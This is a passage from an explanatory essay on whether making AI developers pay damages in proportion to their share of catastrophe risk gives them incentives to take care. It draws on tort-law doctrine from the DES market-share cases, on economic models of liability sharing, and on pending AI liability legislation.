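# Does charging AI developers their share of catastrophe risk make them careful in a race?

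## What the rule charges and what an efficient charge would be

Proportional risk-share liability is a proposed rule for dividing the damages from a catastrophe that any of several artificial intelligence (AI) developers might have caused. Each developer pays a share of the damages equal to its share of the total risk. For example, a company that created a quarter of the risk pays a quarter of the damages, whether or not its system caused the harm.

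AI systems could cause very large harms, for example by helping terrorists build a biological weapon or by crippling a power grid. Only a handful of companies develop AI at the frontier, and they compete. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, counts OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI among them. Taking care requires money and time, while most of the harm from carelessness would fall on people outside the company. Economists call this a negative externality. The textbook response, writes Weil (2024) in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, is to make whoever generates the cost internalize it, which means bearing the cost and so taking it into account. Whether charging a developer a share of the damages achieves this depends on how much its bill falls when it takes more care, compared with how much expected harm falls.

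### When nobody can tell whose system did it

Tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, normally requires a victim to show that the particular defendant caused the harm. *Causation and Forseeability* (Ben-Shahar, 1997), a survey of the economics of the subject, explains that a victim may be unable to show this because several actors created similar risks at the same time, or because the injury surfaced so long afterwards that nobody can trace its origin.

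AI can cause the same difficulty in another way. Ramakrishnan imagines a cyberattack by someone using a model whose weights (the trained numbers that make up the model) anyone can download. A developer that offers its model only through its own interface can log what users do with it. Once the weights are public, the developer has no such record for downloaded copies, and the victims may be unable to show which model the attacker ran. He points out that this gives developers a perverse incentive to release the weights, which is the riskier choice.

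No one knows how often this would happen. Weil expects harms from AI to be fairly, though not perfectly, traceable to particular systems, and certainly more traceable than harms from carbon emissions. If he is right, a share rule is a backstop for the minority of cases in which tracing fails.

In those cases the ordinary standard of proof works badly. Suppose three developers created equal risks and no evidence shows which of them caused the catastrophe. The chance that any given one caused it is one in three. Common-law courts usually hold a defendant liable only if the probability that it caused the harm exceeds 50 percent, so none of the three pays. Each developer can foresee this, so the prospect of liability gives none of them a reason to be careful. Ben-Shahar reports that the legal scholars Saul Levmore and Daniel Farber named this the problem of "recurring misses".

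The economist Steven Shavell's remedy, as Ben-Shahar presents it, is to multiply the damages by the probability that the defendant was the cause. A manufacturer responsible for 40 percent of some type of injury pays 40 percent of the loss in every case, including the 60 percent of cases it had nothing to do with. Over many cases it pays for exactly as much harm as it caused. (A catastrophe does not come in batches of many cases, so here the argument has to run on expected values instead.)

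Not everyone accepts this. David Kaye compared the rules by the size of the mistakes courts would make. If there is a 40 percent probability that a defendant caused a $100 loss, letting the defendant off produces an expected error of $40. Charging the defendant $40 produces an expected error of $48, because the court then charges too much or too little every time. Kaye's arithmetic is right, but he leaves out any effect on behavior beforehand, which is the point of the rule here. Levmore's objection is more serious. He argues that victims who can collect from everybody have little reason to find out who caused the harm. With AI, though, the developers hold much of the evidence, and Ben-Shahar notes that when defendants are the better source of evidence, a proportional rule gives them the greatest incentive to produce it.

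### The Pigouvian standard

Expected harm is the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by the loss it would cause. A one percent chance of losing $600 billion is an expected harm of $6 billion. A developer's marginal contribution is the change in expected harm that its conduct causes, with the conduct of other developers held fixed.

A Pigouvian charge, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, makes a developer pay exactly the extra expected harm that its conduct imposes on others. A safety measure that costs $2 billion and removes $3 billion of expected harm is worth adopting, and a developer under a Pigouvian charge would adopt it because doing so cuts its bill by $3 billion. If the measure cut the bill by only $1 billion, the developer would skip it. This is an example of dilution, in which care lowers the developer's bill by less than it lowers expected harm.

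In principle, a tax could do the same job without a lawsuit. Weil explains that this is hard for AI because the effect of a particular decision at an AI laboratory on risk is much less transparent than the effect of a ton of carbon dioxide on climate risk, which is relatively clear. Share liability only partly avoids this difficulty. A court would still have to compare the developers' risks, but it would need only the ratios between them, not their absolute levels. For example, three equally risky developers would each owe a third whether the total risk was 3 percent or 0.3 percent.

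The rule must also specify when a developer is liable. Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, whereas under negligence it pays only if the harm resulted from a failure to take reasonable care. The analysis below assumes strict liability, so care benefits a developer only by reducing its risk and therefore what it owes.

### How the bill moves

One developer creates risk *r*, and all developers together create risk *R*. Total expected harm, *H*, depends on *R*. The rule divides *H* among the developers in proportion to the risk each creates, so a developer's share is *s* = *r*/*R* and its expected bill is *sH*, which we call its average share.

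Now let the developer add a small unit of risk while its rivals stay put. Expected harm rises by the marginal harm, *H*′, and the developer pays the fraction *s* of that increase. But its fraction rises too, by (1 − *s*)/*R*, and the larger fraction applies to the whole of *H*. Adding the two effects:

change in bill = *s* × *H*′ + (1 − *s*) × *H*/*R*

The last term contains *H*/*R*, the average harm per unit of risk. So the bill changes by a mean of marginal harm, weighted by the developer's own share, and average harm, weighted by everyone else's share.

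A Pigouvian charge would move by *H*′ alone. Subtracting it leaves

gap = (1 − *s*) × (*H*/*R* − *H*′)

If average and marginal harm are equal, the gap is zero and the rule is Pigouvian for small and large developers alike. If marginal harm is higher than average harm, the rule is too weak and dilutes the developer's incentive to take care. If marginal harm is lower, the rule is too strong, and the developer has reason to spend more on care than the care is worth. Either error shrinks as the developer's share grows, and is zero for a sole developer.

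In the simplest case, three equal developers each add one percentage point of risk of a $600 billion loss, and the risks add. Total risk is three percent, expected harm is $18 billion, and each developer's expected bill is $6 billion. If one developer halves its risk, total risk drops to 2.5 percent and expected harm to $15 billion. That developer now accounts for a fifth of the risk, so its expected bill is $3 billion. Its bill has fallen by $3 billion, the same amount as expected harm. Its two rivals each owe 40 percent of $15 billion, which is still $6 billion.

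The developers' bills always add up to total expected harm, so if one developer's care removes $3 billion of harm and its own bill falls by less, its rivals' bills must fall by the rest. Ben-Shahar describes an objection of this kind that the economist Anthony Marino made to market-share liability, a court doctrine that divides damages among makers of the same product by their shares of its sales. Making a product safer does not reduce a firm's sales, so the firm's share of the damages does not fall. If the developer in the example had a fixed one-third share, its care would lower its bill from $6 billion to $5 billion, and its rivals would save the other $2 billion. Dividing damages by share of risk avoids this problem only to the extent that the court can see that the developer's risk has fallen.

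The rule charges a developer for exactly the harm it adds only when average and marginal harm are equal. Suppose a developer's share is one-third and harm averages $6 billion per percentage point of risk. If the next point would add $9 billion of harm, the developer's bill rises by $7 billion, which is $2 billion too little. If the next point would add only $3 billion, the bill rises by $5 billion, which is $2 billion too much.

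When risks are small and independent, their combined probability is very close to their sum, so three separate one-percent chances make 2.97 percent. The difference is larger when one system's danger depends on another's, or when some of the risk is redundant, meaning that another developer's system would cause the catastrophe anyway.

Some harm never enters *r*. Weil's example is a company that releases model weights from which a foreign laboratory learns. The laboratory catches up, an American rival speeds up in response and takes less care, and the American rival's system does the damage. Weil does not think anyone could plausibly hold the first company liable. The calculation above holds rivals' conduct fixed, so even a perfectly Pigouvian charge on a developer's own risk would miss this harm. Such a charge also does not remove the contest incentive, the private gain from arriving first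 that comes at rivals' expense and adds nothing to total value.

A developer may also be unable to pay. An expected bill of $6 billion is a three percent chance of owing $200 billion. A company that cannot pay the full damages it owes is judgment-proof, and its liability, as Lawfare explains, is effectively capped at what it can pay. If each developer in the example has assets of $50 billion, the careful one would lose all of that in a catastrophe whether or not it had halved its risk, since it would owe $200 billion before halving it and $120 billion after. Halving the risk lowers its expected payment from $1.5 billion to $1.25 billion, so it saves $0.25 billion by removing $3 billion of expected harm. The saving is this small because the developer's assets are limited, not because of how the rule divides the damages.

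### The size of the bill

How careful a developer is depends on how its bill changes with its conduct, while the size of the bill affects whether it is in the industry at all. A rule can get either the size or the response to conduct right and the other badly wrong.

A flat charge of $6 billion on each of the three developers, for instance, would make each pay for the harm its presence adds, so none would stay in business unless its work were worth at least that much. But nothing a developer does to its models would change the charge, so it would have no incentive to take care.

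Another rule would charge each developer the whole expected harm. Each would owe $18 billion, and one that halved its risk would owe $15 billion. The $3 billion saving equals the reduction in expected harm, so the developer has the right incentive to take care. Ben-Shahar makes the general point that liability for harm a party could not have prevented does not distort its care, since extra care would not reduce that part of the bill. But such liability can drive out a worthwhile activity, an effect that Shavell called "crushing". A developer whose work is worth $10 billion to itself and to society would close down to escape an $18 billion bill, even though its presence adds only $6 billion of expected harm.

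The share rule passes on both counts in the running example, but it may not when risks interact, as an example from Ben-Shahar shows. Two people independently set fires that could destroy a field worth $100. The first fire alone has a 10 percent chance of destroying it and the second alone has a 20 percent chance, but together they have a 50 percent chance. Dividing the expected loss of $50 in proportion to the separate risks gives bills of about $17 and $33. Yet the first fire adds $30 of expected harm (the difference between 50 percent and 20 percent), and the second adds $40. Both bills are too small, and no other division of $50 would fix both, because the two contributions sum to $70.

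The economists Thomas Miceli and Kathleen Segerson proposed dropping the requirement that the bills add up to the damage. Each party would pay the actual damages minus the damages that would have occurred had it been inactive. The fire-setters would owe $30 and $40, and the surplus over the victim's loss could go to the state as a fine. In theory, both the size of each bill and its rate of change would then be correct. But a court would have to work out what would have happened without each defendant, which is much harder than working out the ratio of their risks. In the three-developer example, this charge is $6 billion each, the same as each developer's share.

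Slowing down doesn't fit neatly under either heading. A developer that releases its model a year later has stayed in the industry, but it has also reduced the activity that creates the risk. Ramakrishnan observes that many risky decisions fit either description. The formula depends on how the delay changes *r*, whichever label applies.

### Where the law stands in late 2026

American law mostly handles AI harms through general tort law, with negligence as the default. According to Ramakrishnan, it is unsettled whether AI models are "products", which would make them subject to the partly strict rules of product liability. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the first major suit over a modern chatbot, a federal trial court in Florida held at an early stage that the chatbot was a product. Product liability would still not cover harm a model does while its developer is using it internally,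 because the developer has not sold or distributed it.

Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports that OpenAI alone faced a dozen suits by August 2026, over allegations including wrongful death and mental distress. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if the courts regard AI as socially useful. In the European Union, a directive due in December 2026 will make it easier to claim compensation for harm from defective commercial AI software.

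Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree about how much a negligence standard would demand of a racing developer. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, draws an analogy to a driver who runs over a pedestrian. Courts ask whether the driver was drunk or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk. He expects them to ask AI companies about established safety practices but not about the decision to build the system. Ramakrishnan thinks a court could well find negligence in the decision to release a dangerous model at all. He cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), a Pennsylvania case in which the court said that marketing a drug too harmful for anyone to use could be negligent. If he is right, negligence covers some of the choices about pace that Weil would leave to strict liability.

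Legislators have been busy, with little enacted so far. California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars a defendant from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Mondaq's *California Eliminates The "Autonomous AI" Defense* stresses that the statute creates no strict liability and keeps the defenses about causation. Most of the pending proposals would go further:

- The federal AI LEAD Act, which Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced in September 2025, would allow claims against developers for defective design and in strict liability, as Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems* sets out.
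- Senator Blackburn's discussion draft of March 2026 would make a developer and a deployer jointly and severally liable where both contributed to the harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). Joint and several liability lets a victim collect the whole sum from either party.
- Senators Hawley and Murphy want civil and criminal liability for developers and operators of AI agents in hacking incidents, reports Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*.
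- Representative Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, reports Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.
- A New Jersey proposal would hold chatbot providers liable for injuries to users even if they took all reasonable care. It had passed neither house when the National Law Review's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products* described it.

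By contrast, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), as introduced in February, would shield a frontier developer from liability for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if it published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that divided government leaves the scope and timing of any federal law uncertain.

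All of this concerns whether a developer pays, or how it splits the cost with its own customers and suppliers, rather than with rivals. A brief search found no statute or court ruling that applies risk shares to AI developers. The closest text is a model law, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy organization. It would impose strict liability for catastrophes, defined by thresholds such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. Liability would be joint and several, and a developer that has paid could recover from the others according to "proportionate causal contribution".

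That is a share rule only within one model's chain of development, because the "others" are the developers who built the base model, trained it further or released its weights. If the victims cannot tell which of three competing models did the damage, they cannot use the provision to divide liability among the three developers. A second model law from the Future of Life Institute (2026) also bases shares on each party's actual contribution within one value chain. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026), an academic proposal, apportions liability by how far each party's intent shaped the harmful output, again within a single supply chain.

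A court could try to build the missing rule from older cases. Ramakrishnan shows that judges have relaxed the standard for proving causation when it would have shut out a whole class of deserving victims, such as people harmed by asbestos or the drug DES. But AI models differ in how dangerous they are, and according to *Beyond Market Share Liability*, courts have insisted that market-share liability can apply only to perfectly interchangeable products. *Beyond Market Share Liability* proposes proportional shares for products that carry different levels of risk, and competing AI models would need a similar rule.

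## The DES drug cases: liability by share of sales

Market-share liability began with lawsuits over diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic estrogen that doctors gave pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. The US Food and Drug Administration allowed this use in 1947 and banned it in 1971, after studies linked the drug to cancer in the women's daughters. The cancer took at least ten or twelve years to appear. By then most families could not find out which company had made the pills the mother took.

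The leading case is the Supreme Court of California's *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell, who had had a malignant bladder tumor removed, sued eleven drug companies. The trial court dismissed her case because she could not name the company that had made the DES her mother took. About 200 companies had made DES from the same formula, and pharmacists filled prescriptions with whichever brand they had in stock.

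California already had a rule for cases where more than one person had acted wrongly and nobody could tell which of them caused the harm. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired toward a third man, and nobody could tell whose shot hit his eye. The court held both liable for the whole injury unless one could show he hadn't caused it. Sindell wanted the same rule applied to the drug companies, but the judges thought her case too different because only five companies were part of the appeal, and quite possibly none of them had made the pills that hurt her.

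Instead, the judges used sales to measure how likely each company was to have made the pills. A plaintiff must sue companies that together sold a "substantial share" of the DES her mother might have taken. Each company then pays its market share of the damages, unless it proves that it could not have made the pills. One company had already escaped liability by showing that it did not make DES until after Sindell's birth. A law review article that influenced the court had suggested a threshold of 75 to 80 percent of the market, but the judges did not set a number. They also expected the rule to make products safer, since a manufacturer is in the best position to discover defects and warn of them.

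Three of the seven judges dissented. Justice Richardson objected that a company might have to pay even though it very probably had nothing to do with the plaintiff's injury. The majority's best answer, in a footnote, follows the same logic as Shavell's proportional damages. A company that sold a fifth of the DES and pays a fifth of the damages in every case pays the same total as if it paid all the damages in a fifth of the cases.

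That equivalence fails if a company must also pay the shares of absent rivals. In *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), the Supreme Court of California therefore made liability several only, so no company owes more than its own share. The court also refused to increase the shares of the companies being sued to cover the plaintiff's full damages. A woman who sues the makers of 80 percent of the DES thus recovers 80 percent of her damages and bears the rest herself.

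### Proving that it was someone else's pill

Other states copied the idea but changed the details. When the New York Court of Appeals decided *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly & Co* (1989), nearly 500 similar lawsuits were pending in the state's courts, and the judges wanted a rule that those courts could administer. They measured each company's share of the national market, because litigants in California had spent years trying to use smaller markets before settling on a national one.

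New York also requires a company that sold DES for use in pregnancy to pay its share even if it can prove that the plaintiff's mother never took its pills, according to Grimm's *Accounting for Risk Disparity*. This rule makes the company's total payments match the harm it caused, though it looks unfair in any single case. Suppose a company made a tenth of all DES and so caused about 10 of every 100 injuries. If it pays a tenth of the damages in all 100 cases, it pays for ten injuries. If it can clear itself in 50 cases and pays a tenth in the other 50, it pays for only five. A court that let companies clear themselves would have to raise this company's share to a fifth in the remaining cases to get the total right.

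The same logic applies to a single catastrophe, but with expected bills instead of totals. Letting an AI developer clear itself doesn't harm incentives if the court raises the shares of the developers still under suspicion to match the evidence. If the court leaves their shares unchanged, all of them can expect to pay too little.

In *Collins v. Eli Lilly* (1984), as the New York Court of Appeals summarizes it, Wisconsin's supreme court thought market shares too hard to define and prove, so it made each company liable in proportion to the risk it had created for the plaintiff. The jury decides how large that risk was, with market share as one piece of evidence. A company can avoid liability by proving that its product could not have caused the injury. In *Thomas v. Mallett* (2005), the court extended the rule, including this defense, to makers of white lead pigment for paint, although their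 pigments were not chemically identical.

The New York judges called Wisconsin's approach the most refined, but they did not want juries to assess scores of companies again in each of hundreds of cases. That objection is much weaker when there is a single catastrophe and only a handful of AI developers.

### Why sales are a good measure of output and a bad measure of care

Dividing liability by share of sales works well when every unit is equally dangerous. Suppose five companies each sell 2 million pills, and each pill causes $10 of expected harm. Total harm is $100 million, and each company's bill is $20 million. If one company sells another 100,000 pills, total harm rises by $1 million. Its share rises from 20 to about 20.8 percent, and its bill rises to $21 million. The company pays for exactly the harm it added, because average and marginal harm are equal.

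Marino's objection applies if the company keeps its sales at 2 million but makes its pills half as dangerous. Harm falls by $10 million, but the company's bill falls by only $2 million. In general, a company saves only its market share of the harm it prevents, which would be half a percent with 200 equal companies.

For DES this may not have mattered much. Grimm considers a "safe" version of DES for preventing miscarriage a contradiction in terms, since the drug itself was dangerous, however it was made. But the Supreme Court of California suggested in *Brown* that removing some component might have made the drug safer. A company could certainly have sold less DES or stopped selling it, and either step would have lowered its share.

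Testing is a harder case. Sindell alleged that the companies had failed to test DES and had relied on one another's tests. If a company had run a proper test and quietly withdrawn its own pills, its bill would have fallen by the harm those pills would have done. If it had published the result and the whole industry had stopped selling DES, it would still have saved only its own share of the damages, even though its test had prevented harm from every company's pills.

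A company can also pay the wrong amount. In *Efficiency Implications of the Sindell-Rexall Rule*, a 1990 *Cato Journal* article, Speir compares a firm that sells safe products with one that sells unsafe products. When each firm pays for the damage its own products do, the safe firm pays less than the market average. Speir finds that the California rule raises the safe firm's costs and lowers the unsafe firm's.

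Suppose that two firms have equal sales, but one firm's products cause $1 million of harm and the other's cause $3 million. Under the California rule each pays $2 million, so the safer firm in effect subsidizes the other by $1 million. The less safe firm can then cut its price and win customers, which increases the harm further. But Speir's comparison assumes that victims could otherwise identify the firm that harmed them. Where they cannot, the alternative is that neither firm pays anything, which benefits the less safe firm even more.

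### Contaminated blood products

Grimm's main example is Factor VIII, a clotting protein that companies extracted from donated blood and sold to people with hemophilia. In the 1980s, HIV contaminated many of these products. As with DES, patients often discovered the injury long afterwards and could not tell which company's product had infected them. In 1991 the Supreme Court of Hawaii and a federal court in Florida applied market-share liability.

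Grimm thinks this was a mistake. The products did the same job, but the risk of infection depended on how carefully each company had produced its own. Dividing damages by sales therefore ignores the very thing the companies could control. He proposes to divide them in three steps:

1. Any company that can disprove causation leaves the case.
2. The court divides the damages among the remaining companies by their relative culpability instead of their national sales.
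3. Companies that effectively reduced the risk of their products receive a discount.

Whether this removes the dilution depends on the weights. The company that halved the danger of its pills now causes $10 million of the $90 million in total expected harm. If the court weights sales by danger, the company's share is one-ninth and its bill is $10 million. It has saved $10 million by preventing $10 million of harm, and each of its rivals still owes $20 million. A smaller reduction in its share would leave some of the dilution in place, while a larger one would save the company more than the harm it prevented. Grimm also wants victims to receive full compensation, so the other companies would have to pay for any excessive discount.

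*Beyond Market Share Liability* offers a test for when such weights are necessary. Courts call products "fungible" when they do the same job, when nobody can tell them apart, or when they are equally dangerous, but only equal danger matters for dividing damages by sales. Where danger varies, a court could adjust sales figures using product tests, as with vaccines, or expert assessments, as with asbestos brake pads. For guns, it could ignore sales figures and divide liability for untraceable injuries according to each manufacturer's share of the injuries that investigators have traced.

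### Models in which firms choose both output and care

The arithmetic so far changes one decision at a time. In practice, a company chooses its sales volume and its level of care together, and each choice affects the other.

Mungan (2024), in *Market Share Liability versus (Random) Strict Liability*, models firms whose products may injure third parties. Each firm chooses its output, taking its rivals' output as given, and total output determines the price (Cournot competition). Each also chooses precautions that make its products less likely to cause harm. Mungan compares market-share liability with ordinary strict liability, under which the firm that caused an injury pays all the damages, but only if the victim can prove causation.

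He finds that ordinary strict liability gives firms at least as much reason for care as market-share liability does, as long as the probability of holding the responsible firm liable is no smaller than its market share. A firm that prevents $10 million of harm saves that sum multiplied by the probability of proof under ordinary strict liability, and multiplied by its market share under market-share liability. If the firm has a 20 percent share and a 30 percent chance of being held liable, it saves $3 million under ordinary strict liability and $2 million under market-share liability.

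Market-share liability also makes the damages a firm pays depend more on how much it produces, so firms produce less. Mungan therefore concludes that it leads to lower welfare whenever his condition on proof holds and ordinary strict liability does not cause firms to produce too much. He also finds that if overproduction is not a concern, making one randomly chosen firm pay would be better than dividing damages by sales. If overproduction is a concern, the court could still choose a firm at random but set damages above the actual loss.

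A lottery is a poor fit for a catastrophe, though. After a $600 billion loss, a lottery would make one of three developers owe the whole sum, while market-share liability would make each owe $200 billion. If each had assets of $50 billion, the victims would collect $50 billion under the lottery and $150 billion under market-share liability. Market-share liability also reduces output in Mungan's model, which counts against it there, but this could be an advantage if the reason for restricting AI is that developers deploy it too widely.

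In a preliminary draft, *Compensation of third party victims, and liability sharing rules in oligopolistic markets*, Charreire and Langlais (2017) compare dividing damages by market share with dividing them equally, so that each of *N* firms pays 1/*N*. They too assume Cournot competition and victims who are not customers, and the firms as a group are strictly liable. Expected harm is *Q*²*h*(*X*), where *Q* is the industry's total output and *X* is its total spending on care. Doubling output quadruples expected harm, while more spending on care reduces it at a diminishing rate. The cost of care does not depend on how much a firm produces.

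With three identical firms, producing one more unit raises a firm's liability by one-third of the added harm under an equal split, and by two-thirds under market shares. The market-share rule charges more because a firm that sells more also takes on a larger fraction of the total liability. It still charges less than the full added harm because marginal harm in this model is twice average harm. Both rules give equally weak incentives for care, since a firm's liability falls by only a third of the harm that its spending prevents.

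Firms therefore produce less under market shares than under an equal split. Since care prevents less harm when output is lower, they also spend less on care. An accident becomes more likely but does less damage, and Charreire and Langlais find that expected harm may rise or fall. Neither rule produces the best combination of output and care. The firms do not necessarily produce too much, because firms with market power hold back output to keep prices up.

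*Market collusion with joint harm and liability sharing* (Baumann, Charreire and Cosnita-Langlais, 2019) reviews several attempts by economists to fix market-share liability. Andrew Daughety and Jennifer Reinganum devised a modified rule that can lead firms to choose the best level of care for any given output. Devra Golbe and Lawrence White argued that efficiency often requires charging firms more than their market shares. One rule they examined charges every firm for the whole industry's harm, which raises Shavell's "crushing" problem.

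Baumann and colleagues find that the choice of rule does not affect collusion if harm rises in proportion to output. If harm rises faster than output, putting more weight on market shares makes it harder for firms to sustain an agreement to produce less. Competition authorities would normally welcome that, but an agreement to produce less of a dangerous product also reduces harm.

### The deterrence defense

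Geistfeld's *The Doctrinal Unity of Alternative Liability and Market-Share Liability* describes an influential group of scholars who see market-share liability as liability for creating risk. A company that has to pay for creating an unreasonable risk has a reason not to create it, whether or not a victim can later prove whose product hurt her. Supporters do not claim that this incentive is perfect. On this view, market-share liability is also fair, since equally careless companies should not be treated differently because one was luckier.

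Making companies liable for risk alone would overwhelm the courts with claims. If a drug injures one user in 10,000, all 10,000 could sue. Market-share liability lets only injured people sue, so the courts would hear one claim instead of up to 10,000, and the money would go to someone who needs it.

Geistfeld cites a 2005 survey which found that no more than twenty American jurisdictions had ruled on market-share liability and that nine had rejected it, typically because it departed too far from the requirement of causation. He thinks the rule can meet that objection because the victim proves that the group caused her injury, as the injured man did with the two hunters, and each member is then liable for its share. That share should depend on the wrongful risk the member created, which may differ from its share of sales.

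The defenders are right about DES, where the likely alternative was no liability, and even a diluted incentive was better than none. The critics have the better argument where investigators can usually find the responsible company, because Mungan's condition holds there.

The California rule deterred carelessness in a second way. In *Brown*, the Supreme Court of California held that a drug company is not strictly liable if it prepared the drug properly and warned of the dangers it knew of or could reasonably have discovered. A DES maker that met this standard would have owed nothing on that account, instead of saving only a small fraction of the harm it prevented. Dilution is a bigger problem under strict liability, where care can only change the size of the share.

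### How AI developers compare with the DES makers

Some of the conditions that made market-share liability attractive also apply to AI. Victims may be unable to tell whose model caused the harm. There are also far fewer AI developers than DES makers, so victims could probably sue all the plausible ones, as in the case of the two hunters, and easily reach a "substantial share" of the market. But DES makers kept no records of who took their pills, whereas AI developers can log the use of models whose weights they have not released. For these models, the chance of tracing harm to the developer may well exceed its market share, in which case ordinary strict liability would give it a stronger incentive to be careful.

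AI clearly fails the condition of equal danger. One developer may test its models thoroughly and restrict who can use them for biology or hacking, while a rival with the same revenue does neither. Liability by share of sales would charge both the same amount. It is also not obvious what to count as sales, since revenue, users and computing time would each give a different answer. A model that escapes its developer's control before release has no sales, so the developer could cause the catastrophe and owe nothing under the formula.

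Every DES pill carried the same defect, but a dangerous flaw in an AI model might exist in only one developer's system. *Beyond Market Share Liability* concedes that no method of dividing damages helps when only one or a few unidentified manufacturers' products have the defect. Its suggestion for guns looks more promising for AI. Courts could divide liability for harms that investigators cannot trace based on the harms they have traced to particular models. That would work only if the developers whose models cause the most small harms are also the most likely to cause a catastrophe. A model often used for fraud, for example, may be no help in building a biological weapon.

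## Two component makers: damages split by relative risk

Weighting sales by danger corrected the dilution in the DES arithmetic because each pill did its harm separately, so one company's care did not change the harm done by its rivals' pills. An AI catastrophe might happen only if two developers' systems both fail, or either system might be enough to cause it. A court could then measure every developer's risk perfectly, divide the damages in exact proportion, and still give the developers the wrong incentive.

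Guttel and Leshem (2014), in *The Uneasy Case of Multiple Injurers’ Liability*, show this with two manufacturers that each make one component of a consumer product. A component is defective with probability 2/3 if its maker takes no care and 1/3 if its maker takes care. If the product injures consumers, their loss is 90. Both makers are strictly liable, so together they always pay the whole loss. The court divides it by relative risk, so a maker whose component was twice as likely to be defective as the other's pays twice as much. The makers cannot sign a contract that fixes how careful each will be.

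### When harm needs both defects

Suppose the product is dangerous only if both components are defective. If neither maker takes care, the probability of harm is 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, so expected harm is 40. It falls to 20 if one maker takes care and to 10 if both do. Guttel and Leshem call such precautions substitutes because one maker's care reduces the benefit of the other's. Care prevents 20 of expected harm if the other maker is careless, but only 10 if the other is careful.

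Suppose care costs 16. Only one maker should take care, because the first maker's care reduces expected harm by 20, while the second's would reduce it by only 10 more. The table shows maker A's total cost, which is its expected liability plus any spending on care.

| | B takes care | B takes no care |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes care** | 5 + 16 = 21 | 6⅔ + 16 = 22⅔ |
| **A takes no care** | 13⅓ | 20 |

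A pays less if it is careless, whatever B does. B faces the same costs, so neither takes care and their total cost is 40. If one of them had taken care, the total would have been 36.

### When one defect is enough

Now suppose that a single defective component makes the product dangerous. Expected harm is 80 if neither maker takes care, 70 if one does and 50 if both do. Guttel and Leshem call these precautions complements. A sound component does little good if the other is defective, so a maker's care reduces expected harm by only 10 if the other maker is careless, but by 20 if the other is careful.

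If care again costs 16, nobody should take it. Two careful makers would spend 32 to prevent 30 of harm, and a single careful maker would spend 16 to prevent 10. But maker A's costs are now as follows:

| | B takes care | B takes no care |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes care** | 25 + 16 = 41 | 23⅓ + 16 = 39⅓ |
| **A takes no care** | 46⅔ | 40 |

This time A pays less if it is careful, whatever B does. Both makers therefore take care and pay 41 each, for a total of 82, although the total would have been 80 if both had been careless. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which both makers end up worse off by being too careful.

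These figures assume that consumers can collect from both makers without showing whose component was defective. Guttel and Leshem find that better evidence of whose component was defective makes the excess worse. If only the makers of defective components pay, a careful maker with a careless partner expects to pay 16⅔ instead of 23⅓, and the partner pays the rest. Each maker would then take care at any cost up to 23⅓, even though care is worth at most 15.

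### The costs at which the rule goes wrong

Very cheap care gets taken and very expensive care does not, as it should be. The trouble lies in between.

| | Cost of care | Who should take care | What the makers do |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harm needs both defects** | under 8⅓ | both | both take care |
| | 8⅓ to 10 | both | each takes care only if the other does not |
| | 10 to 13⅓ | one | each takes care only if the other does not |
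| | 13⅓ to 20 | one | neither takes care |
| | over 20 | neither | neither takes care |
| **One defect is enough** | under 15 | both | both take care |
| | 15 to 16⅔ | neither | both take care |
| | 16⅔ to 21⅔ | neither | each copies the other |
| | over 21⅔ | neither | neither takes care |

In some of these ranges, the makers could reach the right result but might fail to coordinate. For example, when care costs 12 and harm requires both defects, exactly one maker should take care, but each would prefer that the other do it. Guttel and Leshem expect makers that cannot coordinate to randomize. At this cost, each maker takes care about 27 percent of the time in equilibrium, so more than half the time neither maker takes care.

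When one defect is enough to cause harm, makers can lose money by failing to coordinate. If care costs 21, two careful makers pay 46 each, while two careless ones would pay 40 each. But a maker that stopped taking care alone would pay 46⅔, so neither gains by doing so. Guttel and Leshem compare this to an arms race, in which each side would prefer to stay unarmed if it could count on the other to do the same.

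Moving in sequence solves the coordination problem. When one defect is enough, the first maker can skip care at a cost of 21, knowing the second will do the same. When harm needs both defects, the first maker can skip care and leave the second to pay for care. In the remaining ranges, the rule still produces too little or too much care.

### Why the bill and the harm part ways

As in the formula for a developer's bill, care reduces both the total harm and the maker's share of it. When both makers are careless, each pays half. If harm occurs only when both components are defective, one maker's care lowers expected harm from 40 to 20. That would save the maker 10 if it still paid half, but its share also falls to a third, which saves it another 3⅓. Its bill therefore falls by 13⅓. The careless maker's bill falls by the other 6⅔, from 20 to 13⅓.

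When one defect is enough, the same care lowers expected harm by only 10. The careful maker saves 5, its half of that reduction, and another 11⅔ because it now bears a smaller share of the remaining 70. Its bill falls by 16⅔, which is 6⅔ more than the harm it prevented. The careless maker pays the difference, as its bill rises from 40 to 46⅔. Guttel and Leshem call this rent-seeking, because the makers spend more on care than the reduction in harm is worth in order to push the loss onto each other.

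The formula that compares marginal with average harm leads to the same conclusions, as long as marginal harm means the harm from one more unit of the maker's own risk. The risks of two careless makers add up to 133⅓ percentage points.

- When harm needs both defects, average harm is 40 ÷ 133⅓ = 0.30 per point. An extra point of risk matters only in the two-thirds of cases where the other component is defective, so marginal harm is 0.90 × 2/3 = 0.60. Each maker has a half share, so its bill moves by the midpoint, 0.45, which is too little.
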